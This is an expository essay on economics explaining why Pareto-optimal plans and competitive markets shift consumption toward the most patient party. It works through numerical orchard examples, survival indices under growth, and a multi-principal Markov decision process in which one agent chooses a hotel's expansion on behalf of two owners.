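# Why the most patient party comes to dominate Pareto-optimal plans and markets

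## Patience, welfare weights and Pareto-optimal plans

When people who differ in patience share a resource, an efficient plan gives the impatient ones more at first and the patient ones more later. Over a long enough horizon, nearly everything left to share goes to the most patient person. This can happen even if they all start as equals and all gain from the plan. In competitive markets, wealth also tends to shift toward the most patient, although accurate forecasting matters there too.

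Suppose two sisters own an orchard that yields 100 crates of fruit every year, and the fruit does not keep. A crate ten years from now is worth 61% as much as a crate today to Petra, who is patient, but only 14% as much to Ida, who is impatient. Their tastes are otherwise the same. If they start by taking 50 crates each every year, both can gain by trading. For example, Petra could give Ida one crate this year in return for three in ten years. Those three crates are worth about 1.8 crates today to Petra but only about 0.4 to Ida, so both are better off. They can make many more such swaps, and once they have made them all, Ida eats well in the early years and Petra in the later ones.

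### Discounting and curvature

A party's *discount factor*, β, is the number between 0 and 1 by which the party multiplies a benefit's value for each period of delay. Petra's is about 0.95 a year, so a benefit worth 100 to her today is worth 95 if it arrives next year. Ida's is about 0.82. The *discount rate*, ρ = −ln β, expresses the same preference as a yearly rate, which is 5% for Petra and 20% for Ida. A more patient party has a higher discount factor and a lower discount rate. The two rates come from an example in Gollier and Zeckhauser's *Collective Investment Decision Making with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2003). Gollier and Zeckhauser also cite a study of financial decisions by US military servicemen that estimated individual rates from 0% to 70% a year, so the gap between Petra and Ida is plausible.

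*Discounted utility* is the total a party gets from a whole plan, with later years marked down:

U = u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + …

Here c₀, c₁ and so on are what the party consumes in each year, and u is the value, or utility, of consuming that much. With β = 0.5, a utility of 10 now and 10 next year adds up to 15. Paul Samuelson proposed this formula in 1937. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) explains that it assumes each year's utility depends only on that year's consumption, and that people don't care whether their utility is steady or varies over time, beyond what discounting implies. The paper also separates time preference, which is wanting utility sooner rather than later, from other reasons to care less about a future benefit, such as doubt that it will arrive. Patience here refers only to time preference.

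*Curvature*, γ, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. In the standard case, an extra crate is worth c^(−γ) to someone who already has c crates. Doubling someone's fruit therefore halves the value of one more crate when γ = 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, and cuts it to a quarter when γ = 2.

Curvature eventually ends the sisters' swaps, because the more of her later fruit Ida trades away, the more she values what is left. Gollier and Zeckhauser work out an example without this effect, in which everyone needs a subsistence minimum and every unit above it has the same value. An efficient plan then has a single switching date. Before that date, the patient group lives at subsistence while the impatient group takes the whole surplus. Afterwards, the groups change places. With strong curvature, both groups want steady consumption, so their shares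 diverge slowly.

### Why an efficient plan maximises a weighted sum

A plan is *Pareto-optimal* if no change to it would make one party better off without making another worse off, as each party judges it from the start. The 50–50 split is not Pareto-optimal, because the swap helps both sisters. Many very different plans are Pareto-optimal, and they need not be fair. Giving Petra all the fruit forever is one example, since any change that helps Ida would take fruit from Petra.

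Under fairly mild conditions, every Pareto-optimal plan maximises a weighted sum of the parties' total discounted utilities, ΣλU, for some choice of weights. A party's *welfare weight*, λ, is a fixed number that multiplies its total, U. With weights of 2 for Petra and 1 for Ida, one unit of Petra's total counts as much as two of Ida's.

To see why, we can plot each feasible plan as a point, with Petra's total utility on the horizontal axis and Ida's on the vertical. The Pareto-optimal plans lie along the upper right edge of the region these points fill. If the region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, this edge has no dents. Through any point on the edge, we can then draw a straight line that leaves the whole region on one side. Every point on that line has the same weighted sum, with the ratio of the weights set by the line's slope. No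 feasible plan lies beyond the line, so none has a higher weighted sum than the plan where the line touches the region. If the edge has a dent, a plan inside the dent can still be Pareto-optimal, but any line through it has feasible plans on both sides, so no choice of weights gives that plan the highest weighted sum.

The region is convex if the parties can divide the resource and each extra unit of consumption is worth no more to them than the one before. Lotteries also make it convex. If two sisters cannot divide a piano, they can toss a coin for it, and varying the coin's bias gives every point on the line between "Petra gets it" and "Ida gets it".

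The converse can fail when a party has zero weight, as Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) explain in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*. If Ida's weight is zero, any plan that is best for Petra maximises the sum, even one that needlessly leaves Ida worse off. Strictly positive weights rule out such plans, but they also miss some that are Pareto-optimal. Che and colleagues find all the Pareto-optimal plans by maximising in several rounds. Each round uses new weights to choose among the plans that tied in the round before, and the last round gives everyone a positive weight. When parties differ in patience, a party who starts with zero weight never gains any, because multiplying zero by a discount factor still gives zero. "The most patient party" therefore always means the most patient among those with a positive weight.

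The economist John Harsanyi reached the same weighted sum from a different starting point in 1955. His Aggregation Theorem, as Greaves presents it in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, assumes that each person and the group rank risky prospects according to the axioms of expected utility theory, which are rules for consistent choice under risk. It also assumes that if every person ranks one prospect at least as high as another, so does the group, and that if someone also ranks it strictly higher, the group does too. A weighted sum of individual utilities then represents the group's ranking.

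The ruler argument gives weights for one efficient plan at a time, whereas Harsanyi's theorem gives one set of weights for every choice the group might face. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies the theorem to an artificial agent that makes decisions for several people, called its principals. The same weights then hold whatever situation the agent is in and whatever policy it follows. Pitis notes that the theorem fails if the principals use different probabilities.

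### Fixed weights on totals, moving weights on years

There is an apparent contradiction here. The welfare weights never change, and yet the most patient party is supposed to gain weight over time.

Both statements are true because they concern different weights. λ multiplies a party's total, which already includes the discounting. In the expanded formula for U, the coefficient on year t's utility is λβᵗ, which shrinks every year, and faster for Ida than for Petra. A party's *effective weight* in year t is this coefficient rescaled so that all the parties' weights add up to 1. If both sisters have λ = 1, the numbers are as follows.

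| Year | Petra's λβᵗ | Ida's λβᵗ | Petra's effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 54% |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 68% |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 82% |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 95% |

*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) derives a condition for a Pareto-optimal plan. With no uncertainty, the condition is that in each year, λβᵗ times the value of an extra crate must be the same for every party. If this product were higher for Petra than for Ida, moving a crate from Ida to Petra would raise the weighted sum. Since Ida's λβᵗ falls faster, the value she puts on an extra crate has to rise relative to Petra's, and that happens only if Ida eats less. With logarithmic utility, the effective weights are also the shares of the harvest, so Petra gets 82 of the 100 crates in year 10.

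The weights can also be calculated year by year. Alcalá (2016) does this in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, building on 1984 work by Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey. To get next year's weights, he multiplies each party's current weight by its discount factor and rescales the results to sum to one. Petra's weight rises from 50% to 54% after one year and 57% after two.

Suppose the sisters have followed their plan for ten years. As Gollier and Zeckhauser point out, the rest of the plan is still Pareto-optimal, but for a new set of weights, in this case 82 and 18. If the sisters went back to 50 and 50 and solved the problem again, they would get a different plan, and Ida would recover fruit that she had already traded away.

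Alcalá notes that well-known results on the inconsistency of groups with mixed patience assume weights that stay constant over time. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, show that a group can be consistent without a dictator if it gives up time invariance, the requirement that only an option's distance from the present should matter, not its calendar date. Petra and Ida give it up, because how they divide the fruit depends on how long ago they made their plan.

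### What the weights mean

The weight λ depends on the scale used for a party's utility, so it doesn't by itself measure how much that party matters morally. Doubling every number on Ida's utility scale and halving her weight leaves the best plan unchanged. Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes it as a standing criticism of Harsanyi's theorem that nobody can separate the weights from the scale of the utilities they multiply. A weight has moral content only once someone has decided how to compare one person's utility with another's.

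Greaves accepts this much, and so takes the theorem to support at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Amartya Sen and John Weymark also question whether the utilities in the theorem measure well-being at all, since they come from rankings of lotteries. Greaves thinks this objection is largely verbal, because "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory supplied one. Samuelson was more cautious about his own formula, writing that "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed".

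Weights can also reflect wealth. In *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1960), Takashi Negishi proved that a competitive market behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of utilities, with each person's weight inversely proportional to the value of extra income to that person. Extra income is usually worth less to the rich, so the rich have larger weights. These weights reflect who owned what, whether or not the owners deserved it. This matters in practice because some climate-economics models use Negishi's weights to compare policies. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on an article by Elizabeth Stanton, objects that this amounts to multiplying a policy's effect on each person's utility by that person's wealth. *When Does Social Discounting Favor the Young?* (2026) similarly warns that, in comparisons between age groups, a raw weight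 can mix the priority a group deserves with what extra resources are worth to its members and the constraints they face.

Equal weights still favor the more patient sister. With λ = 1 for both, the sum of λβᵗ over all future years is about 20.5 for Petra and 5.5 for Ida. Gollier and Zeckhauser mention one idea of fairness that corrects for this by making everyone's weights add up to the same amount over time. Ida would then start with about 3.7 times Petra's weight, but Petra would still overtake her after a little under nine years. Choosing different positive values of λ changes when Petra overtakes Ida, but not who is ahead in the end, as long as the discount factors stay the same.

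### Where the idea came from

Economists came to this result from two directions. One was the study of saving, which Frederick and colleagues trace to John Rae, who argued in 1834 that nations differ in wealth partly because their people differ in the "effective desire of accumulation". According to HET Website's *Varying Time Preference*, Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that families with different discount rates would end up in two classes, with the thrifty living in bliss and the rest at subsistence.

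The other direction was an argument about competition, which Blume and Easley trace to Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman. Around 1950, they held that firms that fail to maximise profits lose their capital to firms that do. In 1964 Paul Cootner argued that the same happens in the stock market, where traders who forecast better than average grow richer and their forecasts gain more influence on the price. Cootner's version left out patience, but in later models that included it, a trader with accurate beliefs can still lose out to a more patient one.

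## How the weight shifts when a resource can be divided

In the orchard, the sisters' effective weights changed a little every year, and with logarithmic utility their shares of the fruit changed in proportion. The same calculation works for any discount factors, starting weights and curvature, and it gives the year in which the patient party reaches any given share of the harvest. It also shows that in a growing economy, a party with low curvature can end up with nearly everything even though someone else is more patient.

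### From the efficiency condition to a rule

Call the patient party 1 and the impatient party 2, and write u′(c) for the value of an extra crate to someone who already has c. The condition for an efficient plan then becomes

λ₁β₁ᵗu′(c₁) = λ₂β₂ᵗu′(c₂) = the price of fruit in year t

The price here is the amount by which one more crate in that year would raise the weighted sum. Rearranging the first two terms gives

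u′(c₂) / u′(c₁) = (λ₁/λ₂) × (β₁/β₂)ᵗ

The right-hand side is the ratio of the two effective weights. It starts at λ₁/λ₂ and grows by the factor β₁/β₂ every year, without limit. For any number of parties, Alcalá writes the effective weight of party i in year t as

λᵢβᵢᵗ ÷ (λ₁β₁ᵗ + λ₂β₂ᵗ + …)

where the starting weights add up to one.

To get from weights to fruit, we need the curvature. If both parties have the same γ, then u′(c) = c^(−γ) for each of them, and the ratio of what they eat is

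c₁/c₂ = (λ₁/λ₂)^(1/γ) × (β₁/β₂)^(t/γ)

With γ = 2 the ratio of crates is the square root of the ratio of weights, so it moves half as fast in percentage terms. (Alcalá uses the name "effective Pareto weight" for the share of consumption, which matches the effective weight here only when γ = 1.)

The impatient party's consumption tends to zero even if curvature doesn't take this convenient form. Blume and Easley argue that since u′(c₂)/u′(c₁) grows without limit, either u′(c₂) grows without limit or u′(c₁) falls to zero. But u′(c₁) can't fall to zero, because the patient party can never eat more than 100 crates and would still get some value from one more. So u′(c₂) grows without limit, which happens only if c₂ tends to zero. The argument assumes that the harvest is bounded and that an extra crate becomes enormously valuable to someone who has almost nothing. Under those conditions, curvature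 affects how fast the impatient party's consumption falls, but that consumption still tends to zero.

Although a less patient party's weight shrinks toward zero, Alcalá points out that it stays positive at every finite date if it starts positive.

### Two neighbours

Petra and Ida differ greatly in patience. Suppose their neighbours, Anna and Ben, differ much less. Anna's discount factor is 0.97 and Ben's is 0.95, which correspond to discount rates of 3.05% and 5.13% a year. They too share 100 crates a year that cannot be stored. They have logarithmic utility and start with equal weights.

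After one year the ratio of Anna's effective weight to Ben's is 0.97/0.95, or about 1.021, so Anna gets 50.5 crates. After 50 years the ratio is 2.8 and she gets 74. She reaches 90 crates when the ratio is 9, which takes about 105 years, and 99 crates when the ratio is 99, after about 221 years. A general formula for these dates is

t = [γ ln(c₁/c₂) − ln(λ₁/λ₂)] ÷ (ρ₂ − ρ₁)

For the 90% date, t is ln 9 (about 2.2) divided by the gap between the discount rates (about 0.0208), or about 105. The rates enter the formula only through this gap, so two neighbours with rates of 10% and 12.08% would divide the fruit in the same way as Anna and Ben.

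Doubling the curvature doubles both dates, to about 211 and 441 years. The table shows Anna's share of the fruit in these cases and in one where her starting weight is 1%.

| Year | Equal weights, γ = 1 | Equal weights, γ = 2 | Anna's weight starts at 1%, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 50 | 74% | 63% | 3% |
| 100 | 89% | 74% | 8% |
| 200 | 98% | 89% | 39% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 96% | 84% |
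| 400 | over 99.9% | 98% | 98% |

All three columns head for 100%, but someone who looked only at the first century would describe them very differently.

### Starting weights set the date

If Anna's starting weight is 1%, she and Ben get equal amounts about 221 years later than they otherwise would. Every other milestone is delayed by the same amount, because the starting weights enter the formula as a separate term. For example, Anna reaches 90% in year 326 instead of year 105.

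Because that term is a logarithm, even a very small starting weight delays Anna by a limited time. Each tenfold cut in her weight relative to Ben's adds about 111 years to the time she takes to catch up with him. If she started with one millionth of the total weight, she would still catch up after about 663 years.

Curvature doesn't change the date of parity, because two parties with the same γ get equal amounts of fruit whenever their effective weights are equal. Before and after that date, higher curvature brings the shares closer to 50–50. With γ = 2 and a starting weight of 1%, Anna gets 9 crates in the first year instead of 1, and her share then climbs more slowly.

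The meaning of "equal weights" depends on the scale used for each party's utility. The correction that gave Ida a head start over Petra, by making everyone's weights add up to the same amount over time, is the same as multiplying each party's total utility by 1 − β and then weighting the results equally. For Anna and Ben, this gives weights of 0.03 and 0.05 on the original totals, so Anna starts with 37.5% of the weight. Her share reaches 50% around year 25 and 90% around year 130.

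On the original scale, a unit of utility today counts the same for Anna and Ben, while on the new scale, a unit of utility every year forever counts the same for both. We could also choose a scale on which a unit of utility in year 500 counts the same for both, and parity would then arrive in year 500. Anna's and Ben's preferences don't determine which scale to use.

The 1 − β scale also gives very patient parties a very low starting weight. Someone with a discount factor of 0.9999 would start with only 0.2% of the weight against Ben, but would overtake him after about 121 years.

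The 1 − β scale is worth taking seriously here because, with logarithmic utility, the rescaled weights are the ones that two equal owners would reach by trading. In an example with logarithmic traders, Blume and Easley show that each trader consumes a fraction 1 − β of their wealth in every period. If Anna and Ben each own half of every harvest and trade freely, they start equally wealthy. Anna then spends 3% of her wealth on the first year's fruit and Ben spends 5% of his, so Anna gets 37.5 crates and Ben gets 62.5.

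### Tolerance for uneven consumption

The formulas above compare one party with another. A rule in Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, gives the path of each party's own consumption. When the harvest is constant, it is

yearly change in a party's consumption = tolerance × (the group's discount rate − the party's own rate)

*Tolerance* measures how willing a party is to let consumption vary from year to year. It equals −u′(c)/u″(c), where u″(c) is the rate at which u′ changes as consumption rises. In the standard case this is c/γ, so tolerance rises with consumption c and falls with curvature γ. The group's discount rate is an average of the members' rates that gives more weight to more tolerant members.

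In the plan with equal weights and γ = 1, Anna and Ben both start with 50 crates and a tolerance of 50. The group's rate is midway between theirs, at 4.09%. Anna's rate is 1.04 percentage points lower, so her consumption rises by about half a crate in the first year and Ben's falls by the same amount. With γ = 2, their tolerance is 25, and each person's consumption changes by about a quarter of a crate.

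Gollier and Zeckhauser show how sharp the shift can be, using the same discount rates as Petra and Ida, 5% and 20%. They set γ at 0.1, so that both parties barely mind uneven consumption, and set each party's weight equal to its discount rate, the continuous-time counterpart of the 1 − β scale. The two shares are then equal after 9.2 years. Petra's share would rise from about 1% three years before that date to 99% three years after. With γ = 2 and the same weights, it would rise from 44% to 56% over the same six years.

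A patient party has no effect on the group's discount rate if it can't tolerate any change in its consumption. In another of their examples, the more patient of two people insists on perfectly smooth consumption. The other person therefore absorbs every change in the group's income, and the group behaves as if it had that person's higher discount rate.

The shift also depends on how tolerance changes as consumption falls. In the standard case, tolerance falls in proportion to consumption, so Ben gives up each further crate more slowly than the last and never reaches zero. If his and Anna's tolerance instead stayed at 50 crates however much they ate, he would give up about half a crate every year and have nothing left after 96 years, when he would still have 12 crates in the standard case.

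When tolerance rises with consumption, the group's discount rate falls over time. *Discounting under Disagreement* (Heal and Millner, 2013) shows that it approaches the lowest rate among the members.

If the parties differ in curvature and the harvest is constant, the patient party still takes over. In the long run, the impatient party's γ determines how fast this happens. Once Anna has nearly everything, the group's discount rate is close to her own, and Ben's consumption falls at a yearly rate equal to the gap between their discount rates divided by his γ. That is about 2% a year if his γ is 1, and about 0.7% if it is 3.

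### When growth beats patience

So far the harvest has been constant. Growth in the harvest changes the shares only when people have different curvatures. When everyone has the same curvature, the formula for c₁/c₂ doesn't contain the size of the harvest.

Suppose Clara and David own an orchard whose harvest grows by 2% a year. Clara is more patient, with a discount rate of 1% against David's 3%. But her curvature is 3 and his is 1, so as they grow richer, an extra crate loses value much faster for her than for him.

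If Clara and David kept their shares constant, both would eat 2% more each year. The value of an extra crate to Clara would then fall by about 3 × 2% = 6% a year, because her γ is 3. Discounting takes off another 1%, so judged from the start, a crate loses about 7% of its value to her with each year of delay. For David, whose γ is 1 and discount rate is 3%, the loss is about 1 × 2% + 3% = 5%. Later crates are therefore worth relatively more to David. Both can gain if he gives Clara early fruit in exchange for later fruit, so his share grows over time even though he is less patient.

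The general rule is that the party with the lowest value of

ρ + γg

ends up with nearly all of the consumption, where g is the growth rate. It is a special case of a result in Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, that an investor survives only if they have the lowest "survival index". Cvitanić, Jouini and colleagues (2011), in *Financial Markets Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Agents*, set out this index in full, with further terms for risk and for mistaken beliefs. Without those terms, it reduces to ρ + γg. Blume and Easley reach an equivalent rule from their own model. They add that economists usually call γ "risk aversion", which is misleading here, because the result holds in a world with no risk at all. What matters is how willing people are to trade consumption at one date for consumption at another.

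This happens only if growth is fast enough. When g = 1%, Clara and David's sums are both 4%, so their shares never change. Clara takes over if growth is slower than that, and David does if it is faster. Without growth, the party with the lowest discount rate wins. If the economy is growing and discount rates are equal, the party with the lowest curvature wins.

The change is slow in this example. If they start with equal amounts, David has 75% of the harvest after about 124 years and 90% after about 271.

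Clara's effective weight, meanwhile, approaches 100%, because it depends only on λ and β, and her β is higher. In the distant future, a unit of utility for Clara counts for far more in the weighted sum than a unit for David. Her share of the fruit still shrinks, because an extra crate adds so little to her utility once she is rich. Effective weight and consumption share move in the same direction when curvature is equal or total consumption is constant, but otherwise they can move in opposite directions.

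### A shrinking share of a growing harvest

After those 271 years, Clara has only 10% of the harvest. But the harvest is about 225 times as large as at the start, so she eats about 45 times as much as she did in the first year. In the long run her consumption grows by about 1.3% a year, but her share tends to zero because David's consumption grows faster.

In a growing economy, saying that a party vanishes means only that its share vanishes. Ben is worse off because the harvest he shares with Anna never grows, so he gets less fruit as his share shrinks.

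Saving can put a party like Ben in either position. Heal and Millner study a group that owns a productive resource, such as a forest or a stock of capital, and decides how much of it to consume and how much to leave growing. They find that each party's consumption changes by

tolerance × (productivity of the resource − the party's own discount rate)

where productivity is the extra output from leaving one more unit in the stock. Suppose Anna and Ben own such a resource, its productivity is 7%, and γ = 1. Anna's consumption then grows by almost 4% a year and Ben's by almost 2%. The difference between them is the same 2.08 percentage points as in the orchard, so the ratio of their consumption follows the old formula. Being able to save changes how much there is to divide in each year, but it doesn't change how an efficient plan divides it.

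Ben's later consumption depends on how productive the resource remains. If its productivity stays at 7%, he grows richer forever while his share shrinks toward zero. But many resources become less productive as the stock grows; a crowded forest, for example, adds less wood. If this resource's productivity drops below 5.13%, Ben's consumption starts to fall after its long rise. If productivity settles at Anna's 3.05%, her consumption levels off and his keeps falling by about 2% a year.

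### What dominance amounts to

Whether Anna is the winner and Ben the loser depends on where the weights came from.

If Anna and Ben start as equal owners and trade, Ben eats 62.5 crates in the first year and stays above 50 until about year 25. He gives up later fruit in exchange for this earlier fruit, which he values more. The first 25 years make up 72% of the weight he places on all years. Compared with an equal split, the plan benefits Ben as much as nearly 4% more fruit every year would, and Anna as much as nearly 3% more.

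With equal weights on the original scale, Ben gets no such payment. He starts with 50 crates and then gets fewer every year, so he would be better off with an equal split forever. The plan is still Pareto-optimal, but it doesn't compensate Ben for his small share in later years, and he would have had no reason to agree to it if he already owned half the orchard.

Dominance also matters less to the parties at the start than the final shares suggest. If Anna and Ben start as equal owners and trade, Anna's share reaches 90% around year 130. The years after that carry only about 2% of the total weight Anna places on all years, and about 0.1% of the total for Ben.

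This is little comfort to whoever is alive in year 130. If "Ben" is a family or a foundation, the people who then get 10 crates didn't choose the bargain and never ate the early fruit. They care about their own year as much as he cared about his, and they would like to divide the harvest again, but Heal and Millner show that they cannot do this by agreement. An efficient plan is "renegotiation proof", meaning that no later change would be acceptable to every party, because any gain for Ben's heirs is a loss for Anna's. Heal and Millner consider this an attractive feature for public decisions, since a plan that the group adopts unanimously stays in force unless everyone wants to change it. But a unanimity rule protects any efficient plan, including one that gives Anna everything from the first year. Whether the plan is fair still depends on the starting weights and on whether the first Ben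 had the right to bargain for his heirs.

Compensating the less patient party with early fruit also requires giving the two parties different amounts, which is impossible when the same decision applies to everyone.

### Finite horizons, ties and larger groups

Many plans end long before the most patient party dominates. With a constant harvest and given weights, the end date doesn't affect how the parties divide the fruit before it, because the efficiency condition applies to each year separately. If Anna and Ben start with equal weights and their plan ends after 30 years, her share in the last year is 65%, as it would be in year 30 of an endless plan. Over such a period, the starting weights matter more than patience. If Anna started with 1% of the weight, her share would still be only 8% at the end of a 100-year plan.

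*Pareto-Optima for a Generalized Ramsey Model* (2019) gives a numerical example with four households over 100 periods and constant interest and wage rates. More patient households generally consumed later. But without default, the most patient household consumed a nearly constant amount throughout. When default was possible, it ran up large debts and consumed more than any of the others. The households' initial capital also seemed to affect the results. The model may depart from the simple pattern because it has a budget constraint that the orchard lacks.

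If two parties tie for the lowest discount rate, neither gains on the other. Suppose Anna has a twin, Amy, who is just as patient. Ben's share shrinks toward zero, and the ratio of the twins' starting weights permanently determines how they divide the fruit between them. If Anna's weight is three times Amy's and γ = 1, they end up with 75% and 25%. A near tie takes a very long time to resolve. If the discount rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point, the starting weights are equal and γ = 1, the more patient party needs about 2,200 years to reach a 90% share.

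With more than two parties, one party can hold the largest share for centuries before a more patient one overtakes it. Suppose Eve, whose discount factor is 0.99, joins Anna and Ben with 1% of the weight, they split the rest equally, and γ = 1. After 100 years Anna has 78% of the fruit, Eve has 12% and Ben has 10%. Eve overtakes Anna around year 191 and has 90% of the fruit by year 300.

Gollier and Zeckhauser extend this to a group with members at every discount rate from zero upward. The average rate is 5%, high rates are rarer than low ones, γ is 2, and each member's weight is proportional to their discount rate. The group's own rate starts at 7.5%. Members with rates above that consume less and less from the start. Everyone else's consumption rises until the group's rate has dropped to their own, then falls. By the paper's formula, the peak comes in year 20 for a member with a rate of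 5%, year 60 for one with 3%, and year 260 for one with 1%. Every member with a positive discount rate eventually loses consumption to more patient members, because there are always some with lower rates.

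## When everyone must live with the same decision

Anna and Ben could each take a different amount of fruit, but many shared decisions don't allow this. Two owners of a hotel either expand it or leave it as it is, and both have to live with the result. An efficient plan can then favour the less patient owner only by making the early decisions as that owner prefers. The weights shift toward the more patient owner as in the orchard, but the decisions change in jumps. If the owners have a limited list of options, after some date the plan is exactly what the more patient owner would choose alone.

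### One policy, several principals

The standard model for such problems is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of states, such as "small hotel" and "large hotel", and the actions available in each state. Every action brings an immediate reward and leads to the next state, sometimes partly by chance. The past matters only through the current state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards.

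Most work on these processes uses a single reward and a single discount factor. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives each principal their own rewards and their own β, while one agent chooses every action for all of them. The agent maximises the sum of the principals' discounted totals, which is the weighted sum from before with every λ equal to 1. Other weights fit into the same model, because multiplying a principal's rewards by λ is the same as weighting their total by λ.

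### The hotel

In their main example, Alice and Bob own a small hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it once, in any year. Each loses $1 million in the year of the expansion and earns $6 million every year after that. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Both are far less patient than anyone in the orchard, which keeps the numbers small.

Alice would like to expand at once and Bob would like never to expand. In general, an owner of this hotel favours expanding if their discount factor is above 4/7. If they wait k years and then expand, Alice's total in millions is 9 + 2(2/3)ᵏ and Bob's is 4.5 − 2.5(1/3)ᵏ. Together that makes

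13.5 + 2(2/3)ᵏ − 2.5(1/3)ᵏ

| Years of waiting | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never expand | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The best plan is to wait two years, which neither Alice nor Bob would choose alone. Judged from the start, Alice loses 0.67 and Bob gains 1.67 if they wait one year. With each further year, her added loss shrinks by a third and his added gain shrinks by two-thirds. If they wait a second year, she loses another 0.44 and he gains another 0.56, so it is still worth waiting. If they waited a third, she would lose another 0.30 and he would gain only 0.19.

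Before discounting, Bob's gain from a year's delay is always 2.5 times Alice's loss. They should therefore wait until her effective weight is at least 2.5 times his. Her weight starts equal to his and doubles relative to it every year, so it passes 2.5 times his in year 2, when it reaches 4 times his.

This date depends on the starting weights, as it did in the orchard. If Alice started with 1% of the weight, they would wait eight years. If their utilities are scaled so that one unit every year forever counts the same for both, Bob starts with twice Alice's weight, and they wait three years.

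### Why the plan has to keep count

When everyone has the same discount factor, the best policy can depend on the state alone. The hotel plan must also depend on time, because it leaves a small hotel small in the first two years and expands it in the third. The agent has to know how many years have passed since the start, but it needs no other memory and no randomness.

Without a count of the years, Alice and Bob could expand at once, for a total of 13, never expand, for 13.5, or leave the choice to chance each year. If they expand with probability 1/4 each year, the expected total is 13.67. (Bahmani and colleagues print 1/4 as the probability of waiting, but that would give only 13.25.) The best possible probability gives 13.68, still well short of 14.11.

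A policy that ignores the date is also harder to find. Bahmani and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any such policy reaches a given total, so no known method is fast on all large problems. Their proof uses two principals with discount factors of 0.54 and 0.4, and a choice between losing 1 now to gain 1 in every later step and gaining 1 now but losing 1 in every later step. The patient principal prefers to lose first, and the impatient one prefers to gain first. The total is higher with the impatient principal's preferred option if the choice comes after two steps, but with the patient principal's if it comes after three.

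In the proof, the process can arrive at the same choice after two steps or three. An agent that knows how many steps have passed can answer differently in each case, but one that doesn't know must settle on a single answer for each choice. Finding the best combination of these answers is as hard as 3-SAT, the well-known problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true.

### Finding the best plan

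Bahmani and colleagues find the best plan in four steps.

1. Solve the problem for the most patient principal alone. In each state, keep every action that is best for them and discard the others.
2. Among the remaining actions, keep those that are best for the next most patient principal, and continue in this way down to the least patient. The actions left at the end make up the long-term policy.
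3. For each discarded action, calculate what every principal would gain or lose if the agent took it once and then returned to the long-term policy. Find the step, κ, from which no such departure raises the total.
4. Follow the long-term policy from step κ on. For the steps before κ, work backward, choosing the action in each state that gives the highest total in view of what will happen later.

In the hotel, the first step leaves only "expand at once", which is worth 11 to Alice and 2 to Bob. Waiting, the discarded action, adds 1 to the total in year 0 and 1/9 in year 1, but would subtract 1/9 in year 2. So κ is 2 and the best total is 13 + 1 + 1/9, or about 14.11.

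Bahmani and colleagues show that the total for any policy equals the total for the long-term policy plus the expected gains and losses from each departure, measured one at a time. So if no departure after κ brings a gain on its own, no combination of them does either.

The formula for κ follows from the way the weights shift. With two principals, a departure in step t gains the less patient one β₂ᵗ × gain and costs the more patient one β₁ᵗ × loss. It stops raising the total once (β₁/β₂)ᵗ is at least as large as gain/loss. Taking logarithms gives

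κ = log(gain / loss) ÷ log(β₁/β₂), rounded up

For the hotel this is log 2.5 ÷ log 2, or 1.32, which rounds up to 2. If several actions are discarded, κ for the whole problem is the largest of their values.

With more than two principals, the loss is the loss to the most patient principal the departure affects, and the gain is the total gain to everyone less patient. The formula discounts all of those gains using the next most patient principal's discount factor. The others' gains shrink faster than this factor implies, so departures may stop being worthwhile before κ.

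The main result is older than this paper. In *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994), Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz proved that when there are finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy stops depending on the date after a certain time, and they gave an algorithm for finding it. They were thinking mainly of investments and of projects with different time scales, where one decision-maker might apply several discount factors. *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting* (Carmon and Shwartz, 2008) gives an extended version of the algorithm, with the same tie-breaking order and the same backward calculation. Bahmani and colleagues, who don't cite this work, apply the idea to several principals and add the proof about policies that ignore the date.

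### How long the others keep their say

The table uses the formula to show when the more patient of two principals gets their way on a decision, assuming they start with equal weights. Each row uses a different ratio of what the less patient principal would gain from a departure to what the more patient one would lose.

| Gain / loss | Alice and Bob | Petra and Ida | Anna and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
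| 2.5 | year 2 | year 7 | year 44 |
| 10 | year 4 | year 16 | year 111 |
| 100 | year 7 | year 31 | year 222 |
| 1,000 | year 10 | year 47 | year 332 |

Each tenfold increase in the ratio delays Anna by about 111 years, the same delay that a tenfold cut in her starting weight caused in the orchard.

Control therefore passes to Anna at different dates for different decisions. She gets her way from the start on anything that matters at least as much to her as to Ben. But if a decision matters a thousand times as much to him, the plan can follow his wishes for more than three centuries.

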